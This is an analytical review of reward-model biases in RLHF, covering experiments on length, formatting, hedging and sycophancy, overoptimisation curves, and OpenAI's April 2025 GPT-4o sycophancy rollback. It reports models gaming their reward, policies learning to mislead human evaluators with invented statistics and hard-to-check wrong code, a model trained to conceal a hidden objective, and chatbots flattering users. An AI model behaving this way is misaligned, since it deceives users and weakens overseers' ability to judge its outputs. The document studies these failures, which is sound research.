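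For length, people chose the longer version in about a third of the 89 usable pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60% of pairs. Noise doesn't explain this result. The rewriting prompt was to add words without adding content, so the participants were probably rejecting padding. The four reward models behaved as they would if they had learned to reward length instead of the information that often comes with it.

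For jargon, the reward models' choices appear unrelated to people's. The models chose the answer with jargon 47.5% of the time and the participants chose it 20.9% of the time. At those rates, unrelated choices would disagree on about 49% of pairs, and the actual figure is over 50%. But the training labels also differ from the new participants' choices. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time, which is much closer to the models' rate than to the participants'. The models may have learned their labels fairly well and then been compared with people whose tastes were different. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the training labels as human choices, although most Skywork labels came from other models.

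The gap is widest for vagueness, where the human evidence is also weakest. The questions required expertise, so three of the researchers judged these pairs, and they knew they were looking for vagueness. In the one example they print, the vague version is a list of short items with headings such as "Diverse Applications", while the specific version is ordinary prose. If many pairs looked like this, some of the apparent preference for vagueness is a preference for structure.

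#### Two correlations with opposite signs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in a feature between two answers correlates with which answer is preferred. On the edited pairs, the correlation across the five features averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. On average, people slightly preferred the answer with less of the feature, while the reward models more strongly preferred the answer with more of it.

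The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. The sizes are correct, but the signs are opposite. On average, the reward models went against human taste, whereas "three times" suggests that they exaggerated it. The averages also hide differences between features, since people strongly preferred structure but avoided length, jargon and vagueness.

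### Formatting and the judges who supply labels

In an earlier study with simpler edits, *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed a feature such as bold type from chatbot answers, making 200 pairs of answers with and without each feature. They tested GPT-4 Turbo as an LLM judge and several open preference models. The table gives the win rate of the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win.

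| Feature | People, in Arena votes | GPT-4 Turbo | ArmoRM | FsfairX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold type | Favoured | 89.5% | 98% | 95.5% |
| Lists | Favoured | 75.8% | 50.5% | 68.5% |
| Exclamation marks | Favoured | 80.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| Agreeable opening ("Sure, here are ...") | Favoured | 88.8% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| Emojis | Not favoured | 86.8% | 55% | 15% |
| Links | Not favoured | 87.3% | 27% | 64.5% |

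ArmoRM is the reward model whose scores supplied many of the Skywork labels, and FsfairX is a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 700,000 pairs from many sources. The column for people shows only whether a feature was more common in answers that Arena voters chose. For example, 18.5% of chosen answers and 15.8% of rejected ones contained exclamation marks. The chosen and rejected answers also differed in many other ways, so this column is much weaker evidence than the rest of the table.

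People, GPT-4 and both reward models all favor answers with bold type. GPT-4 also favors emojis and links, but the Arena votes don't show this preference, so a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels could learn a preference that few human raters have. Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which GPT-4 ranked one solution to a trigonometry problem below another, then reversed the ranking once the first solution had bold type.

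The instructions to the judge matter too. Zephyr, a language model trained on GPT-4's UltraFeedback labels, has an implied reward of the kind Christian and colleagues calculated. That reward gave bold type a win rate of only 37.5% and lists exactly 50%. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 was instructed to grade truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately, which Zhang and colleagues suggest made formatting less likely to affect the result.

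A slight imbalance in the training labels can produce a large skew in a reward model's choices. In the training data for FsfairX, exclamation marks appeared in 15.4% of the preferred answers and 15.9% of the rejected ones. A slight penalty is enough to decide most pairs that differ in nothing else, and FsfairX scored the version with exclamation marks higher only 28.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the labels. They built a training set from UltraFeedback without any answers that used bold type or lists, and trained a reward model on it. Bold versions won 57.5% of the time and versions with lists 51%. They then added pairs in which the chosen answer had the feature and the rejected one did not. When these made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the win rates rose to 88% for bold type and 77.5% for lists. This is strong evidence that reward models easily learn preferences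 for visible features from whoever supplies the labels, and good reason to doubt that a small bias in a large dataset will be lost among the other labels.

### Confidence and hedging

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached confidence ratings to answers and found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to answers with high ratings, though by varying amounts. A higher rating improves an otherwise identical answer only if the answer is right.

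*One Bias After Another* tests whether reward models make this distinction. It covers three recent models from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a language model that predates current chatbots. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version scored highest. They then checked whether each reward model gave the high-confidence version the top score mainly on questions where it also ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and zero for the oldest, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

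A second test used hedging in ordinary words. Each answer began with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four sets with known answers, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A good reward model might reasonably score a correct answer higher without the hedge, but it should still score a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one.

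Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. For the Llama-based Skywork model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, accuracy fell 27.1 points, from about 73% to 46%, which is below the 50% expected by chance. On the mathematics questions, it scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The same thing happened in the earlier invented example, where a wrong answer with enough confidence beat a correct one.

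The answers in this test showed no working, so a reward model had to recall the solution or compute it from the question. If it could not do either reliably, the score gap between right and wrong answers would be small, and a fixed penalty for hedging could easily reverse it. A right answer with full working might still outscore a wrong one despite the same hedge. The test also used only one hedging phrase, which is out of place in an answer to a simple sum.

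The same models usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. The Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged version higher in only 0.7% to 10% of cases, depending on the question set. The AllenAI model was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

Human raters also dislike hedging, but their dislike looked much milder in the datasets. No people judged these pairs, and the dataset label counts measure something different, so they can't show exactly how much the reward models exaggerate that dislike. The mathematics result still suggests some exaggeration, because many raters could solve a school problem and would forgive a few cautious words before the right answer.

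### Agreeing with a mistaken user

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues used the misconceptions described earlier to test the reward model from Claude 2's training. A persuasive false answer that agreed with the user scored higher than a short correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

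The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a preference for flattery than it seems. The short corrections gave no further details, and a closely related reward model had selected the false answers, so Claude 2's reward model could have been responding to the false answers' length, detail or polish. The comparison with an explained correction is fairer. It is also the one that people judged, and their judgments showed a similar decline on harder misconceptions. On these pairs, the reward model seems to share a weakness with its raters, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that feedback from non-experts may not be enough to remove it.

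*One Bias After Another* avoids most of the difference in persuasiveness by having the reward model score bare answers that agree or disagree with the user, whose question ends with "I think the answer is ...". The researchers kept only questions where the model had ranked the correct answer first without the user's opinion. Favoring the user's wrong answer is then hard to defend as a reasonable response to uncertainty, although the model may sometimes have ranked the correct answer first by luck.

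| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |

The DeBERTa model agreed with the user about as often when the user was wrong as when the user was right. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models did much better but still agreed with a mistaken user in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. All five models agreed with mistaken users more often on mathematics than on general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong answers. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the rates were 51% on mathematics and 12% on the general-knowledge questions.

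A reward model that reliably tracked the task would have kept ranking the same answer first, so these results are direct evidence against the view that reward models learn the task, at least for short factual answers. They don't establish that the models learned from raters to favor agreement with the user, because nobody asked people to judge the same pairs. The preference could also come from the base model, or from a broader link between agreement and quality learned from cases where the user was right.

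### Longer solutions to the same problem

*One Bias After Another* tests the effect of length on school mathematics problems, where a solution can be made longer without changing its final answer. A small Llama model wrote a correct solution to each problem, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often the original and expanded correct solutions each scored above the incorrect one.

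| Reward model | Correct, normal length | Correct, expanded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones at normal length, but it strongly favoured expanded ones. Its apparent accuracy of 83.7% came almost entirely from this preference for length. The four newer models favoured shorter solutions, and the AllenAI model lost 25 points when the correct solution was lengthened. The researchers attribute this to training data that developers had selected to remove the older bias. If they are right, the new bias comes from the developers' correction rather than from raters disliking long answers.

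The researchers rewrote these solutions only once, however, and the Llama model may have added awkward passages or small mistakes that a reward model would be right to mark down. The mathematics result also doesn't show that newer reward models penalise length in general, since their scores still rose with length on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2. The correlations were 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model.

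Those correlations mix answers to different prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers and may also lead to higher scores whatever the answer. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes this problem. When the researchers drew 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, the average size of the correlation was 0.32 across all prompts but only 0.10 within a prompt. Most of the apparent effect of length was therefore due to differences between prompts, which don't affect which answer a reward model picks for a given prompt.

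### Writing style and position

*One Bias After Another* is also the source of the earlier finding that scores vary with an answer's resemblance to particular language models' writing. For this the researchers edited nothing. They took 4,800 existing answers and calculated how probable each one was according to ten language models. For each language model m they then computed

Δs = s(m) − median of s over the other nine models

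where s is the log probability of the answer per byte of text. A high value means that the answer is more typical of model m than of the others. Subtracting the median matters because some text is likely under every model, which says nothing about any one model's style.

All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This doesn't look like a simple preference for the base model's own style, because the scores from the Skywork models built on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B barely correlated with how typical the text was of their own base models (0.06 and −0.05). The older DeBERTa model gave higher scores to text typical of Llama 2, a language model from the same period, while the three Skywork models gave that text lower scores.

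Either explanation given earlier, a learned style or better writing by newer language models, could account for this change. The calculation also pools answers to different prompts, and the results for length show how misleading that can be. The evidence for this bias is the weakest of any in the paper.

Position effects are easier to establish because the content stays the same. The researchers changed the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions and found that each reward model's accuracy depended on that position. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, and the other four tended to favour the first over the last. The effect was generally small for newer models on general-knowledge questions and larger in mathematics. Reward models seldom score multiple-choice answers in ordinary training, so this probably has little effect on chatbots, but it shows that scores can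 depend on features unrelated to quality.

### Which biases come from raters

These results fall into four groups, according to how the reward models compare with people.

| Comparison with people | Biases |
| --- | --- |
| Shared | Liking structure and bold type; sometimes choosing a persuasive falsehood over a correction |
| Probably exaggerated | Dislike of hedging |
| Reversed | Liking padded and vague rewrites; in newer models, marking down long but correct solutions |
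| Not found in human raters | Liking emojis and links, in GPT-4 and some models; resemblance to particular language models; position |

For length, "reversed" refers to two cases. On Arena questions, people chose the shorter rewrite, but the reward models tended to score the longer one higher. In mathematics, newer reward models gave long solutions lower scores, although raters in preference datasets have usually favoured longer answers.

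Jargon and sycophancy don't fit the table well. People avoided jargon, while the reward models showed almost no preference, so the models lack a human dislike. Sycophancy looks shared in the overall rates of Bharadwaj and colleagues, but people and reward models often disagreed on individual pairs, so it is unclear whether they favor the same kind of agreement. LLM judges differ from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, so developers who replace human raters with such judges may make this bias worse.

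The shared biases support the view that a reward model is a model of its raters, because people show the same tastes and weaknesses. The reversed biases are harder to explain that way. If people dislike padding and the reward model rewards it, the model has learned a rule that worked on its training pairs but doesn't match what people want when only the padding changes. Neither group of biases supports the view that reward models simply learn the task.

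The sorting is provisional because the study's participants were not the raters who labeled the models' training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited people in the United States and Britain, who had three or four minutes per comparison and had to justify each choice in writing. The votes and machine labels in the training data came from other sources, under other instructions. Each feature had about 90 usable pairs, so each human skew is also uncertain by up to about ten percentage points either way. A bias that looks reversed may therefore partly reflect a difference between two groups of raters, as the jargon labels suggest.

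Researchers could check this by giving the edited pairs to whoever labelled the training data. That would be difficult with crowd workers who have since left, but easy with ArmoRM, which is publicly available. If ArmoRM also scored the padded and vague versions higher, the models trained on its labels would have accurately reproduced its preferences. The error would then come from ArmoRM or the labels used to train it.

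## Training against a reward model: laboratory experiments

Researchers who test a reward model with edited answers have to guess which feature might mislead it. Training a policy against the reward model can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for, because the policy produces many kinds of answer and shifts towards the kinds that score well.

Training also helps researchers distinguish rater error from fitting error. On ordinary answers, the reward model's score, people's approval and task quality mostly rise and fall together, but they can diverge as training raises the score. Researchers can then ask people what they think of the answers and check the same answers against a known standard.

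| Score | Approval | Task quality | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The reward model is good enough for this much training |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | The policy exploits fitting error |
| Rises | Rises | Doesn't rise | The policy exploits rater error |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | The reward model judges the task better than the people do |

The last pattern would best support the view that reward models learn the task, but none of the experiments below found it. The test is limited because a policy can exploit both errors at once, and because a fall in approval points to fitting error only if the judges have similar tastes to the raters who supplied the labels.

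### Summaries that people came to reject

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues ran this kind of test with human raters. They trained several summarising policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the drift penalty so that some policies moved much further from their starting point than others. The raters then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

With light training, the raters liked the summaries more than before. With heavier training, approval fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually people liked the higher-scoring summaries less. The judges came from the same trained workforce that had labelled the data, so the gap probably came from the reward model's errors in predicting its own raters' preferences rather than from a difference in taste.

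Another of their tests shows one way it did so. Raters made small edits to improve summaries, and the larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. An error like this does little harm to accuracy on a test set where few pairs depend on it, but a policy in training can produce answers that trigger it every time.

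Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by ROUGE, a simple formula that measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by the reward model.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring such curves precisely takes far more human judgements than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a second reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

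They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the policy's own answers. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, they found that the gold score changed by

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

In both formulas, a describes the early gain and b how quickly further optimisation undoes it. For best-of-n, the divergence follows directly from the number of answers drawn:

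KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. These values are invented, but they show how the best-of-n formula behaves.

| Answers drawn (n) | Distance d | Change in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here. Drawing more than about 147 answers makes the chosen one worse on average, although its proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting point, because it implies an infinitely steep gain there.

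Larger proxy models and more labels each delayed or softened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the distance at which the gold score peaked. The drift penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It had much the same effect as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

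#### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Random mistakes in the proxy can't by themselves explain a falling gold score. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the expected gain in gold score is

gain in proxy score × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the policy does less well than its score suggests but never gets worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better among the training pairs, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and a policy can lengthen its answers past the point where extra words help.

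Collecting new labels on the policy's latest answers should reduce this problem. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

The gold model is correct by definition in this experiment, so any difference between its scores and a proxy's is fitting error. If the gold model had learned people's preference for confident prose, a policy that became more confidently wrong would count as improving. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their curves show how quickly a policy can reach outputs where the proxy no longer predicts the gold model's scores accurately, regardless of whether those scores reflect the quality of the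 answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same shape in methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When quality is measured by GPT-4's choices, the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiment as its closest precedent, but notes that the experiment gave no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the decline.

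### Errors that several reward models share

If a reward model's mistakes arise by chance during training, averaging several reward models should cancel many of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with T5, a family of small language models from Google. For each model size, they pretrained five copies that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels.

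The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models built on different pretrained copies each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. This might not matter if several answers were about equally good, but reward models from other copies also gave the chosen answers clearly lower scores than the model that had picked them. Each choice therefore partly reflected one model's quirks, because the labels had not determined which unusual answer should score highest.

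Averaging the scores of several reward models helped, especially when the models were built on different pretrained copies. For summaries picked by best-of-n, the win rate against the starting policy was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five built on the same pretrained copy, and 90% with five built on different copies. These win rates were measured with a larger reward model trained on the same labels.

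Averaging did not remove some errors because all five reward models made them. After Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot policy with reinforcement learning, about 50% of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much of the original text. The labels had only a slight bias towards longer summaries and copying, which training greatly amplified.

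The lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among chosen and rejected answers. That suggests a fitting error caused by something the reward models had in common, such as the kind of text they were trained on. But people might have approved of the lists, since other studies found that people strongly prefer structured text. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the new answers. They used the larger T5 reward model and PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen the preference labels. PaLM 2's judgments showed more over-optimisation than the T5 model's, which is a reason to distrust judges trained on the same labels as the reward model under test.

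A third policy learned from labels about facts instead of preferences, through a reward model that checked whether each summary was consistent with the source article. The policy's summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Training on a factual standard instead of approval can still produce poor summaries if the standard covers only part of what makes a summary good.

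Length is the simplest feature that a policy can exploit. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and reported that this reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting policy. The longer answers may have been more useful, or the judges may simply have preferred long answers. Either way, a higher win rate after RLHF doesn't prove that the reward model had learned anything subtler than length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller policies tend to rely more on simple features such as length.

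### More convincing but no more correct

To detect rater error, researchers need tasks with known answers and raters who haven't seen those answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reading comprehension and programming. They evaluated policies before and after reinforcement learning, using 250 questions for each task.

In the reading task, a policy built on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and the other to Arena votes. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, far too long to read in that time.

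In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the students' judgements almost as closely (0.59) as those judgements correlated with one another (0.63).

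| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, Arena reward model | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

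This is the pattern expected when a policy exploits rater error. The false-positive rate in the last row includes only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained policy. But they were poor judges from the start. Guessing between two options gives an error rate of 50%, and on the reading task they did only a little better than that before the policy's training, and worse after training with the task-specific reward model.

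The trained policy supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote, and their tangled structure made mistakes hard to find by reading. Wen and colleagues contrast this with earlier cases in which a policy exploited its reward model but people could easily see the answers were bad. As a check, they also trained policies on true correctness. Those policies became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong.

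#### Problems with the reading experiment

Researchers who later re-ran the published code found that it made the reading task nearly impossible. During training, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so the policy usually couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. In the re-run, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

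The critics then repeated the training against a reward model for general preferences, using a newer language model that could take in the whole passage. They also gave the reward model the passage and had the policy reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the score. When they put the cuts back, accuracy was much lower, but it still didn't fall during training as the score rose, so the newer model or the reasoning must have made some of the difference.

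This re-run covered only one of the three experiments, and no people judged the new answers. The code had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but the critics doubted that this explained most of the programming result.

The original team replied that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated raters who have no time to check it. The second point is partly convincing, since raters often judge claims without the source. But the 2024 paper presents its set-up as ordinary practice and doesn't mention either restriction. The restrictions matter because when the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can improve little except the policy's persuasiveness.

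The reading results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes language models misleading, but better evidence that persuasion learned from a reward model also works on people. The evaluators had the passage and earned twice as much for a correct decision, yet they accepted many more wrong answers, as one would expect if reward models share some of their raters' weaknesses. The programming result is less affected, but it used a fixed rule in place of a reward model, so it shows the effect of a reward that imitates hurried checking rather than what reward models learn.

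### Whether the policy knows what scores well

A policy can learn to mislead people without representing that it is doing so. Wen and colleagues probed the RLHF policy's internal activations for such a representation. An earlier version of the method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On the RLHF policy, the probe did little better than guessing. The probe may have targeted the wrong signal, or the policy may not have represented which of its programs were wrong.

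*Diff Mining* (2026) reports that Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about how reward models score responses, then to conceal them while other researchers tried to uncover its hidden objective. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. Another was that they penalise a particular way of writing Kotlin code.

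*Diff Mining* compares language models' word probabilities before and after fine-tuning, and "chocolate" and "Kotlin" are among the words that stand out for this model. The beliefs had evidently affected which words it was likely to write. A policy's beliefs about what scores well can therefore be separate from any beliefs about what makes a good recipe, and can shape its answers.

However, the researchers supplied these beliefs. In ordinary RLHF, the policy receives only scores, and it may write longer answers simply because training made them more likely. It can do this without any beliefs about reward models, just as a reward model can predict a rater's judgments without representing the rater.

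### How training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is the clearest example of how a mild preference in the labels can become a strong tendency in the policy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' 2023 finding that optimising against preference models sometimes reduced truthfulness in favour of agreement. Shapira and colleagues have since worked out when this should happen.

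They start from the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective. Rearranging the earlier formula for that policy gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting policy agrees with it 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1.0 higher than every correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(1/β).

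| Penalty β | Answers that agree with the user |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |

A score gap of 1.0 means raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. With a weak penalty, the policy agrees much more often than that, even though the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly. The raters only chose between pairs of answers and never said how often a chatbot should give each kind.

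The outcome also depends on how often the policy agrees with the false belief before training. Starting from 1%, a penalty of 1 raises the rate only to about 2.7%. The highest scores can also matter more than the averages. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. Agreement has the higher average score, and with β = 1 its rate rises slightly, from 20% to about 21.5%. Stronger optimisation can then make the policy less sycophantic: with β = 0.5, the rate falls below 1%, because the policy concentrates on the few corrections that score 5.

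Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, and three open reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and a larger reward model was no less likely to favour them.

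The researchers divided the prompts by whether agreement scored higher, then applied best-of-n to answers from a policy built on Llama 3. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the scores had predicted. A version of the same policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, but it came from a public collection and may have been trained against a reward model other than the three the researchers had measured.

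These reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. Style may explain part of the preference for agreement. The language model that wrote the answers was instructed not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong when agreeing, and to check the facts when correcting. The agreeing answers may therefore have sounded more assured, and reward models tend to score assured answers higher.

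Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy comes from people's preferences rather than from a failure of reward modelling. Their theory assumes this, because it describes a reward model that fits its raters as well as possible. Their experiment doesn't test it, since no people judged the 128 answers to each prompt. The preference labels examined earlier favour agreement only slightly, and they do so partly because users were often right. Some of the reward models' preference for agreement could therefore be fitting error.

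*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a comparison can't record why the rater preferred an answer. More labels of the same kind would reproduce whatever bias the raters have. But comparisons don't inevitably lead to sycophancy, since the reward models in the experiment favoured corrections on most prompts, and best-of-n sampling then made the policy more truthful.

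Who compares the answers may matter more. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they judge answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. The existing data are mixed. Arena voters and Community Alignment raters both judged answers to their own prompts, but only the Arena voters clearly favoured agreement. A direct test would compare the choices of people who wrote the prompts with those of people who had never seen the prompts before.

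## Evidence from deployed chatbots

The people who judge a public chatbot's answers are usually those who asked the questions. Shapira and colleagues expect raters to favour agreement most strongly in this situation. In April 2025, OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on its users' judgements and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT called them geniuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt,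 the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover such things as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

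An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall. If the primary signal has 60%, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead, even if both signals are as accurate as before. Using the earlier formula for the best policy, with a penalty β of 0.25 and a starting policy that flatters 20% of the time, the first weighting lowers flattery to about 5% and the second raises it to about 36%.

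OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal consists of. If it is a reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons, like InstructGPT's, then that reward model was discouraging flattery. This would be evidence against the idea that RLHF on ordinary preference labels inevitably produces flattery. But the signal could also come from LLM judges or written rules, in which case the episode would provide little evidence about paid raters.

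#### What the tests showed

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with other users'. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

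The A/B test wasn't an independent check on the new reward signal, because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things. A policy that had learned to earn thumbs-up would probably do well on it. The model may have exploited users' weaknesses as judges, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. But OpenAI had also tried to improve the model at science and coding, so users may have liked some of its answers because they were better.

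Accounts differ on how clearly staff had warned about the problem. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

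#### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could compare ChatGPT's answers with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, which include a rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, did so in comments to Fortune (2025) and said that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It replied that no evidence supports anyone being a literal deity, but one sensible answer doesn't show that the sycophancy was gone.

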